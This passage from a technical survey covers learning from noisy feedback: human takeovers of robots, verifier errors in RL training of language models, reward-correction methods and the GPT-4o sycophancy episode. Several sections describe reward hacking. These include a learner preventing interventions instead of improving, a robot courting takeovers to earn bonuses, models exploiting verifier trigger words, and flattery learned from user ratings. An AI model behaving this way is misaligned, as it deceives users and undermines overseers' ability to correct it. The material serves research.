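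Teegavarapu and colleagues' model of stalled progress caught 61% of takeovers in held-out data, while a model based on the quality of the current action caught 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress model flagged were actual takeovers, so progress explains the timing of takeovers better than action quality does but still leaves most of it unexplained.

### Using the takeover as a penalty

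All the methods so far copy the human's rescue to some extent. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may notice danger and slam on the brakes just before a collision, but the car shouldn't learn to do the same. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. A standard reinforcement learner then looks for behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers.

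RLIF needs no window. If a takeover always follows the turn towards the road 20 steps later, the turn has an expected return of about −0.83 with a discount factor of 0.99, while steady driving has a return near 0. Slowing for a pedestrian is not blamed in the long run, provided the robot is just as likely to turn towards the road after doing something else. Learning this takes many attempts, as in the two-door example.

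Luo and colleagues report that in simulation, RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant, with a larger gap when the supervisors were poor at the task. But most of their simulated supervisors took over promptly, usually with a probability near 95%, when the robot's action was clearly worse than a reference. RLIF did worse with human supervisors and less data. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise training runs of 8,000 and 12,000 steps, RLIF failed to learn either task. Korkmaz and Bıyık also got unreliable results from RLIF and suspected that it had too few samples.

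A learner that minimizes takeovers might also find ways to prevent them without behaving better. This is a risk for any method that learns only from interruptions, such as the emergency stop studied in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026).

### When the rescue is clumsy

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how good people's takeovers were. They trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after a given action, compared with the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Full demonstrations by people averaged 1.91, while takeover actions averaged 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it started. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

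The reference policy may undervalue the human's actions. If a person grasps an object from the left but the policy was trained only on grasps from the right, its estimate for the left could be too low. Teegavarapu and colleagues found such differences in strategy between people and the trained robots. Even so, the result is a problem for HG-DAgger, which imitates the human's corrections, and for LfDI, which assumes that everything the human does has zero cost.

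Their own method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a suggestion worth exploring. Each takeover action earns a small bonus on top of the task's reward, and the learner also weakly imitates the human. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, the bonus would also raise the value of whatever caused the takeover. Suppose a takeover lasts ten steps, each with a bonus of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99. The mistake just before it would then have a value of about 4.7, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The robot would learn to make the mistake so that the human takes over, which closely resembles the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found with human praise.

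Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates, or critics. The task critic learns from the task's reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, trains towards

$$r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Because the value of the next step comes from the task critic, a bonus counts only toward the action that earned it, not earlier ones. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew. Using two robot arms, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of test attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%. The best competing method succeeded in 0% and 30%, though each pouring figure comes from only ten attempts.

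Q-OIL stops the takeover from rewarding the earlier mistake, but does not punish the mistake. It relies on the task's own reward for evidence that the mistake hurt performance. A robot without a measurable goal would have no such reward.

### Timing as a clue to the goal

The moment of a takeover can also help the robot infer what its supervisor wants. Suppose the robot passes the turning to the bakery at three seconds and the turning to the chemist at five, and the owner takes over at 3.5 seconds. An owner who wanted the bakery might take over around then with a probability of 0.4, and one who wanted the chemist with a probability of 0.1. If both destinations were equally likely beforehand, the bakery is now 80% likely, before the owner has steered anywhere. In general, for a planned path $\xi$, a takeover time $t_c$ and a goal $g$, with all goals equally likely at first,

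$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi).$$

Wang and colleagues tested this on 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who supervised a robot arm placing blocks into coloured holes. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths, some aimed at the wrong hole. A neural network estimated when a person with a given goal would step in, based on features of the motion such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal. A second model predicted the goal from where the person grasped the arm and which way they first pushed it.

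Combining the two models located the goal better than either did alone, as long as the correction began within the first 90% of the robot's path. Many participants waited until the end of the path to correct the robot, and when Wang and colleagues included these late corrections, the combination did worse than the grasp and push alone. By then people often grasped the arm close to the hole they wanted, so its position already indicated the goal. Timing also added nothing once the correction was over, because people usually let go near the goal. Timing is therefore most useful for predicting the goal while a correction is still in progress.

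This kind of inference can be wrong when the supervisor reacts slowly. If the owner wanted the bakery but took over at 5.5 seconds, the timing would suggest the chemist. A program that learned its timing model from similarly slow people would account for this, but only if their delays were fairly consistent.

### Pushes whose reason the robot cannot represent

Even when a correction is prompt and its target is known, the robot still has to work out which feature of its behaviour was wrong. For example, someone at a table might push away a robot arm carrying a cup because it came too close to their face, and the push might happen to lower the arm too. If the robot's model of what people care about includes only the height of the cup and the length of the path, it cannot represent distance from a face.

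Suppose the robot considers two explanations for the push, that the person wants the cup lower or that they want a shorter path, and thinks them equally likely. If a push like this one has a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second, Bayes' rule makes the first 80% likely, even though neither explains the push well. The robot wrongly learns that the person prefers the cup lower, and further pushes made for the same actual reason will strengthen that belief.

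Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observe that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because the robot still assumes that one of its explanations is right. In their method, the robot estimates how well its best explanation accounts for the correction, which they call situational confidence, and learns less when the fit is poor. In a simplified version, a robot with a confidence of 0.1 would move only a tenth of the way from 50% to 80%, to 53%. They applied the method to a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical pushes.

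This keeps the robot from learning something false, but it still doesn't learn why the person pushed it. The arm will pass close to the person's face again, and the person will have to push it again. The robot may also discard useful feedback when someone pushes it for a reason its model already includes, because a clumsy push can fit that model poorly. To learn what the person wanted when the model lacks the relevant feature, the robot needs a way to acquire that feature.

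People can help identify the earlier mistake by saying why they took over. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor describes the fault in words, such as a collision with the coffee machine's steam handle. A model that handles images and language finds the relevant objects in the camera image and writes a short program that determines when the correction applies and scores how badly the robot is violating it. The system then checks that the score was higher in the steps before the takeover than while the human was in control. If it was not, the model revises the program.

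On a simulated task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, this approach reached 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a variant of HG-DAgger that received at least as many. In another test, Bahety and colleagues taught the system about the steam handle with one correction, then deliberately steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented the collision every time. The method can't yet deal with reasons that involve force or hidden properties, such as a cup being too hot to hold.

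The choice of window also affects the alarm threshold, which the system sets at the lowest score it recorded before any takeover, among the steps where the correction applied. A longer window can lower this threshold but never raise it, so a single harmless moment early in a long window can make the robot change course when nothing is wrong.

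## Random and patterned errors in feedback

A language model answers a probability problem with "0.5". The answer key has "1/2", so a verifier that compares the two strings marks the answer wrong. This feedback is immediate and clearly applies to that answer, but it is false. The harm from such errors depends mostly on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

### When errors average out

Let $r$ be the mark an answer deserves, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the verifier fails a right answer with probability $a$ (the false-negative rate) and passes a wrong one with probability $b$ (the false-positive rate), and that nothing else about the answer matters. Right answers then get an average mark of $1-a$ and wrong ones $b$. One formula covers both:

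$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mark}] = b + (1-a-b)\,r$$

Right answers still score higher on average as long as $a+b$ is below 1. Even a verifier that fails most right answers can meet this condition. If it fails 85% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones, $a+b$ is 0.9. Right answers then average 0.15 and wrong ones 0.05, so with enough training a learner would still come to prefer right answers.

Random errors weaken the training signal. When each answer's advantage is its mark minus the group's average, $b$ appears in both terms and cancels, leaving on average the true advantage multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$. In the earlier group of eight answers with two right, the advantages were +0.75 and −0.25. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, they average +0.525 and −0.175. This training scheme, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), usually also divides by the spread of the marks in the group, which changes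 the factor somewhat. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and uses $J$ to organize the results on random ones. In theory, a model learns more slowly when $J$ is positive but below 1, learns nothing when it is 0, and gets worse when it is negative.

### When errors follow a pattern

The formula no longer applies if the chance of a wrong mark depends on how the answer looks. Suppose a verifier marks 60% of right answers written in words as wrong and passes 50% of wrong answers that copy the answer key's layout, but errs on only 5% of all other answers.

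| Answer | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Right, written as a number | 0.95 |
| Right, written in words | 0.40 |
| Wrong, in the layout of the answer key | 0.50 |
| Wrong, in any other layout | 0.05 |

A verifier that seems good enough overall can still teach a model to give wrong answers on some problems. If one right answer in five is in words and one wrong answer in five has the answer key's layout, the overall error rates are $a = 0.16$ and $b = 0.14$, so $J$ is 0.70. But on a problem whose answer is a phrase, such as "no solution", all of the model's right answers may be in words and all of its wrong ones in the key's layout. If it produces equal numbers of each, the average mark is 0.45, so right answers get an average advantage of −0.05 and wrong ones +0.05. More training makes this worse, because the advantages have the wrong sign on average.

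The same verifier does less damage on a problem with a numerical answer, because the model can earn 0.95 by writing the right number and only 0.50 for a wrong answer in the right layout. The harm therefore depends on which alternatives the model can find.

Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi review, added patterned errors to a verifier's feedback on arithmetic tasks. A model trained with a correct verifier solved 85.6% of problems, but it solved 0.6% when the verifier passed wrong answers containing a trigger, the word "python". When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the model levelled off at 64.3%. It did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward. The damage depended on how much reward an answer gained from the trigger, multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger at the start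 of training.

Patterned false negatives also change behaviour. In the same experiments, a model learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows $a$ and $b$, there is a simple correction. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. For a mark $m$ of 0 or 1, their formula becomes

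$$\hat r = \frac{m-b}{1-a-b}$$

When $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, right answers pass 80% of the time and wrong answers pass 10% of the time. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

The correction matters most in tasks where the number of rewards varies. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point for reaching the door, but a faulty sensor also reports a point on 5% of all other steps. A ten-step trip to the door earns 1.45 points on average, and wandering for 100 steps earns 5. Without discounting, the robot learns to wander, although $a+b$ is only 0.05. The false points act like the generous praise that taught agents to circle. The correction brings the average for an ordinary step back to 0, so going to the door again earns more on average than wandering.

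Correcting the rewards before GRPO normalizes them achieves little, because subtracting the group's average already removes $b$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the division by $J$. Gupta and Joshi note that the versions for language models therefore apply their corrections after normalization.

The corrected rewards are also noisier. For the verifier that fails 85% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones, a pass counts as 9.5 and a fail as −0.5. The reward for a right answer still averages 1, but it is usually −0.5. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of samples a learner needs grows by a factor of at most about $1/J^2$. This bound is about 2 for $J = 0.7$ and 100 for $J = 0.1$, and the method breaks down as $a+b$ approaches 1.

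In tests on five Atari games, the correction improved the average score of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. In some experiments, learners trained on corrected rewards did better than learners trained on the true ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the noise left after correction made the learners explore more.

Designers rarely know the error rates, so Wang and colleagues also estimate them from repeated observations. If the same action in the same state earns eight passes and two fails, the program can treat the pass as the true reward and the fails as errors. This method requires the true reward to be fixed, and it can't detect an error that recurs every time, such as a verifier always rejecting the correct answer "0.5", because the repeated observations all agree.

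*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to errors large enough to change which policy is best. It still models errors as probabilities that one reward level turns into another, so it doesn't cover a verifier whose errors depend on an answer's style.

### When no correction is possible

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives it the maximum reward. A person would recognize the fault immediately, but the robot observes only that showering gives a high reward and other activities, such as baking cakes, give a low one. It would observe the same rewards if showering were truly valuable and the sensor failed during baking.

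Everitt and colleagues proved this. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a rule that converts it into the observed reward. Each possible world has a mirror world in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the conversion rule is adjusted so that the robot observes the same rewards. Over 100 steps, the robot's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

Suppose the best policy earns 90 in the first world and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 90. A robot that earns $G$ in the first world falls short of the best by $90-G$ in that world and by $G-10$ in the mirror world. The two shortfalls add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more, whatever the robot does. If the designer can't rule out any kind of corruption, every policy has a worst-case shortfall of at least half the largest possible one.

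The theorem is compatible with the correction for known error rates, because Wang and colleagues assume that errors are random and that the learner can estimate their rates. The theorem shows that the learner needs some such assumption and can't derive it from the observed rewards. Weak assumptions may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also considered environments with a limited number of corrupt states and many truly rewarding ones, where the learner could move freely between states. Even there, a learner that reasoned about possible corruption could do almost as badly as the worst policy.

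"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" offers two partial solutions. One is to let the robot learn about a state from outside it, for example from stories about how people behave, so that it doesn't have to rely on a faulty reward in the shower to judge whether being there is good. The other is to make the robot optimize less hard. Suppose 100 states look good, but five of them are corrupt and show the maximum reward. A robot that picks the highest reward always ends up in a corrupt state, while one that picks at random among the 100 ends up in one 5% of the time. Randomizing works only if the good states far outnumber the corrupt ones.

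### Verifiers that reject correct answers

Automatic checkers used in language-model training can mislabel correct answers as wrong. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two other language models re-marked the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. When Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand, they disagreed with the models on only one.

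The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas $a$ is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. If nearly all the answers the checker accepted were correct, $a$ was only about 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure from MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, on which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

These errors follow patterns. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. The error rate can also depend on how hard the problem is. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

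False negatives also do the most harm on hard problems. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so if all the answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a problem, and each has a one in eight chance of being right. The chance that all eight are wrong is 34%, but if the verifier rejects 40% of right answers, the chance that all eight fail rises to 54%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar gap early in training on 5,000 hard problems. The checker found no correct answer for half of the problems, while the language models that re-marked the answers found none for 35%.

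Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks every answer the rule-based checker rejects. It added about 6% overhead to training. The table compares models trained with and without it.

| Model and test | Rule-based checker alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, problems with hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three standard tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
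| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problems with hard-to-check answers | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three standard tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Nearly all of the gain is on a test Xu and colleagues built from answers that rule-based checkers tend to get wrong. But they graded the three standard tests with Prime Verifier itself, which may have marked some of the additional correct answers wrong.

A second check on rejected answers can only turn fails into passes, so it lowers $a$ but may raise $b$. Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV passes wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Language models that act as verifiers often pass wrong answers. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same test.

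Other attempts at better verifiers have brought modest gains. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another approach estimates $a$ during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small verifier, then corrects for $a$. This correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, but the gain with real verifiers was 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, the correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

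### How much noise training tolerates

Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their feedback. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the marks for 40% of the problems, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. With 50% of the marks reversed, where $J$ is 0, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

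Reversing the marks for whole groups of answers does less harm than reversing individual marks. Plesner and colleagues found that a model stayed within 2 points of its normal performance when they reversed up to 15% of groups, but lost 3.0 to 4.7 points when they reversed 10% of individual marks. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are right and the verifier marks them all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model. If it marks only one wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −0.875, and the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

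False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. On programming tasks with a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also reports that false positives are more harmful, in its case for agents whose rewards come from a model that compares images with instructions.

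The formula for the average mark doesn't predict this difference, but rare successes may explain it. If one answer in ten is right, a false negative rate of $a = 0.6$ and a false positive rate of $b = 0.1$ mean that 31% of the answers that pass are right. Swapping the two rates leaves $J$ at 0.3, but only 14% of the answers that pass are then right, because most answers are wrong and 60% of those now pass. If nine answers in ten were right, false negatives would add more noise than false positives, so the ranking may not hold for a model that already does well.

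### Disagreement and error in human preferences

Errors in human preferences are harder to define because there is no correct answer to check them against. Suppose people prefer answer $x$ to answer $y$ 90% of the time, but accidental slips reverse 20% of the recorded choices. The record then shows a preference for $x$ in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. A reward model trained on these choices still gives $x$ the higher score, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

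The correction for known error rates carries over. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a reversed label and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, a designer can replace the loss for a recorded preference for $x$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(x \text{ preferred}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y \text{ preferred})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss with the correct labels. As with marks, the correction requires knowing the error rate and amplifies noise as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5.

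Agreement between labellers doesn't show how often they make mistakes. If everyone has the same preference but each person slips 20% of the time, two labellers agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. They agree equally often if nobody slips but 20% of people prefer the other answer. In the second case, correcting for slips would erase the minority's preference. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since labellers who all favour long answers will agree. The same person's judgement can also change with the learner's past behaviour, as it did when people rated the virtual dogs.

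Methods designed for random errors may not help with patterned errors that people share. Gupta and Joshi report that when label errors depended on features of the behaviour people were comparing, a leading noise-robust method did significantly worse in some settings. A method with no explicit noise handling often did better.

### Thumbs-up for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened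 its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Such a signal can seem useful at a low weight but favour the wrong answer at a higher one. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users give a thumbs-up to 60% of honest answers and 90% of flattering ones. If this feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer averages 0.92 and the flattering one 0.82. At 40% the two are equal, and above that the flattering answer scores higher. Feedback from more users would make the estimated percentages more precise but would not remove the bias.

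The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, but they did not accurately measure what OpenAI wanted, which included honesty. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The same bias affected the tests before release. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one among a small number of users, partly using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model did well. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the model.

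The case doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* reports an anecdote about people punishing honesty directly, from posts by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. He recalled that users reacted angrily when ChatGPT's memory feature showed them profiles with remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", and said that training towards flattery followed. This is one person's recollection, with little detail about how the training worked.

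### Can random rewards improve a model?

If every answer passes with a probability of 50%, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and $J$ is 0, so the marks contain no information about which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that training on such marks still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
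|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, 50% of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

To reward wrong answers, Shao and colleagues took problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded it for giving that answer, which is different from simply reversing the marks. They suggested that the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning because many of these answers were nearly correct. They also suggested that the model had to produce a readable final answer to earn the reward.

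Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to something else, a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, clipping stops the update from pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, after which random rewards can push it down but not up. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

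For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this included writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% under random rewards. Before training, 61% of the model's answers with code were correct, a much higher share than of those without code. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

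When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved and others got worse, by chance. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards, or got worse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for a competing explanation, that the model had already trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report the paper's main evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a new test that the models couldn't have trained on, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Training with random rewards might then just help the model recall answers it had memorized.

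Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. But these problems are also harder, and a habit of writing code may help less with them.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and identifies layers that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. But its tests count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had switched to a better method would also produce some of these cases.

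Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family, and its authors believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. The paper attributes the effect to the strength of the model and finds the clipping bias too small to act as a learning signal. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although the model almost never wrote code.

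The two sides disagree less about whether models learn anything new from random rewards. The February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' abstract says that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Random rewards can evidently bring out something a model already has, either a good method or a memorized answer, but there is no good evidence here that a model can learn new mathematics from them.

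The dispute also weakens the evidence that training tolerates noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The same effect may partly explain Qwen2.5-7B's good score with 40% of problems reversed, since Shao and colleagues found that it also improves when rewarded for wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train each model with random rewards and test it on problems published after its training data ended. The difference between the run with random rewards and the run with the verifier's marks would show how much the model had learned from those marks.

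## Where probability goes when an answer is penalised

Suppose a verifier correctly marks a language model's answer wrong, and training makes that answer less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers must still add up to 1, so at least one other answer becomes more likely. The penalty doesn't specify which one. That depends on the probabilities the model already assigns to the other answers, so the same penalty can make a right answer more likely in one model and a different wrong answer more likely in another.

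### One penalty, step by step

A language model gives every possible next token a score $z$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The same arithmetic applies to a choice between four whole answers, A to D, if each has its own score. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising $z_i$ slightly therefore raises $\log\pi_i$ at a rate of $1-\pi_i$, and raising another answer's score $z_k$ lowers it at a rate of $\pi_k$. A penalty, which is an advantage of −1, reverses both directions. With a step size of $\alpha$, the policy-gradient update is

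$$z_i \leftarrow z_i - \alpha(1-\pi_i), \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + \alpha\,\pi_k \quad (k \neq i).$$

The penalised answer's score falls, and every other answer's score rises in proportion to its own current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After penalising A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
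| After penalising D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

A penalty for A lowers its score by 0.40 and raises B's by 0.30, so B catches up. A penalty for D lowers D's score by 0.99, but this frees little probability for the other answers because D had only 1%. It also raises A's score by 0.60 and B's by only 0.30, so A's probability rises and B's falls. After three penalties for D, A has 86% and B has 12%.

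For small steps, a penalty on answer $i$ raises the probability of another answer $k$ only if $\pi_k + \pi_i$ is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.458 here. Every other answer meets this condition when A is penalised, but only A meets it when D is penalised.

If B is the right answer, penalising A helps but penalising D does harm, even though the verifier correctly marked both as wrong.

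### Training on wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from penalties alone. ("Negative reinforcement" here means punishment.) They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem per round. One version of each model learned only from its wrong answers, each scored −1, and another learned only from its right answers, each scored +1. They also trained versions with PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

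They measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in $k$ tries. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 256 sampled answers to a problem are right, the problem counts as 0.8% solved at one try and fully solved at 256. The score at one try measures how reliable the model is, and the score at many tries measures the range of problems it can solve at all. The table gives the results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

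| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with praise at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement with one try and did not lower the score with 256 tries. Training on right answers alone made the model worse than the untrained model with four or more tries. The AIME figures for 256 tries are less reliable because each problem accounts for 3.3 points.

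Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Training on wrong answers raised its one-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on, while training on right answers did not improve the score.

Zhu and colleagues explain the results with the softmax update. A penalty moves probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, while rewarding one answer takes probability from all the others, including other correct ones. Penalties also do little damage to basic knowledge. If a wrong answer contains a token to which the model gave 99% probability, such as an ordinary piece of grammar, the penalty lowers that token's score by only 0.01 times the step size. The penalties stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

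This explanation is incomplete, because rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones amount to the same objective. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so maximising the first minimises the second. Averaged over every answer the model could give, the updates are identical. The difference in results must therefore come from learning from a few sampled answers at a time, and from details such as clipping.

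A small example shows how sampling could matter. Suppose a model gives two right answers, A and B, with a probability of 0.3 each, and a wrong answer, C, with a probability of 0.4. If it gives A and is praised, the probabilities become about 0.55 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.24 for C. If it gives C and is penalised, they become about 0.39, 0.39 and 0.21. Both updates lower the probability of C by a similar amount, but after the praise the model is almost three times as likely to give A as B, so A is also more likely to be praised next. Repeated over many updates, this can eliminate B. This account fits Zhu and colleagues' measurements, in which the spread of the model's probabilities stayed close to its original level with penalties alone and fell quickly with praise alone.

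The size of the improvement is weaker evidence than the difference between the two kinds of training, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues report no run with random rewards for comparison. With penalties alone, scores also fell noticeably after hundreds of updates, but this did not happen when Zhu and colleagues kept the positive reward at a tenth of its usual weight.

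### Penalising answers the model would not give

Zhu and colleagues' models were penalised for their own answers, which tend to be ones they are likely to give. In preference training, the rejected answers often come from people or from other models. A common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ by minimizing

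$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If both start at 10%, and the preferred answer ends at 5% and the rejected one at 1%, the loss falls, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers.

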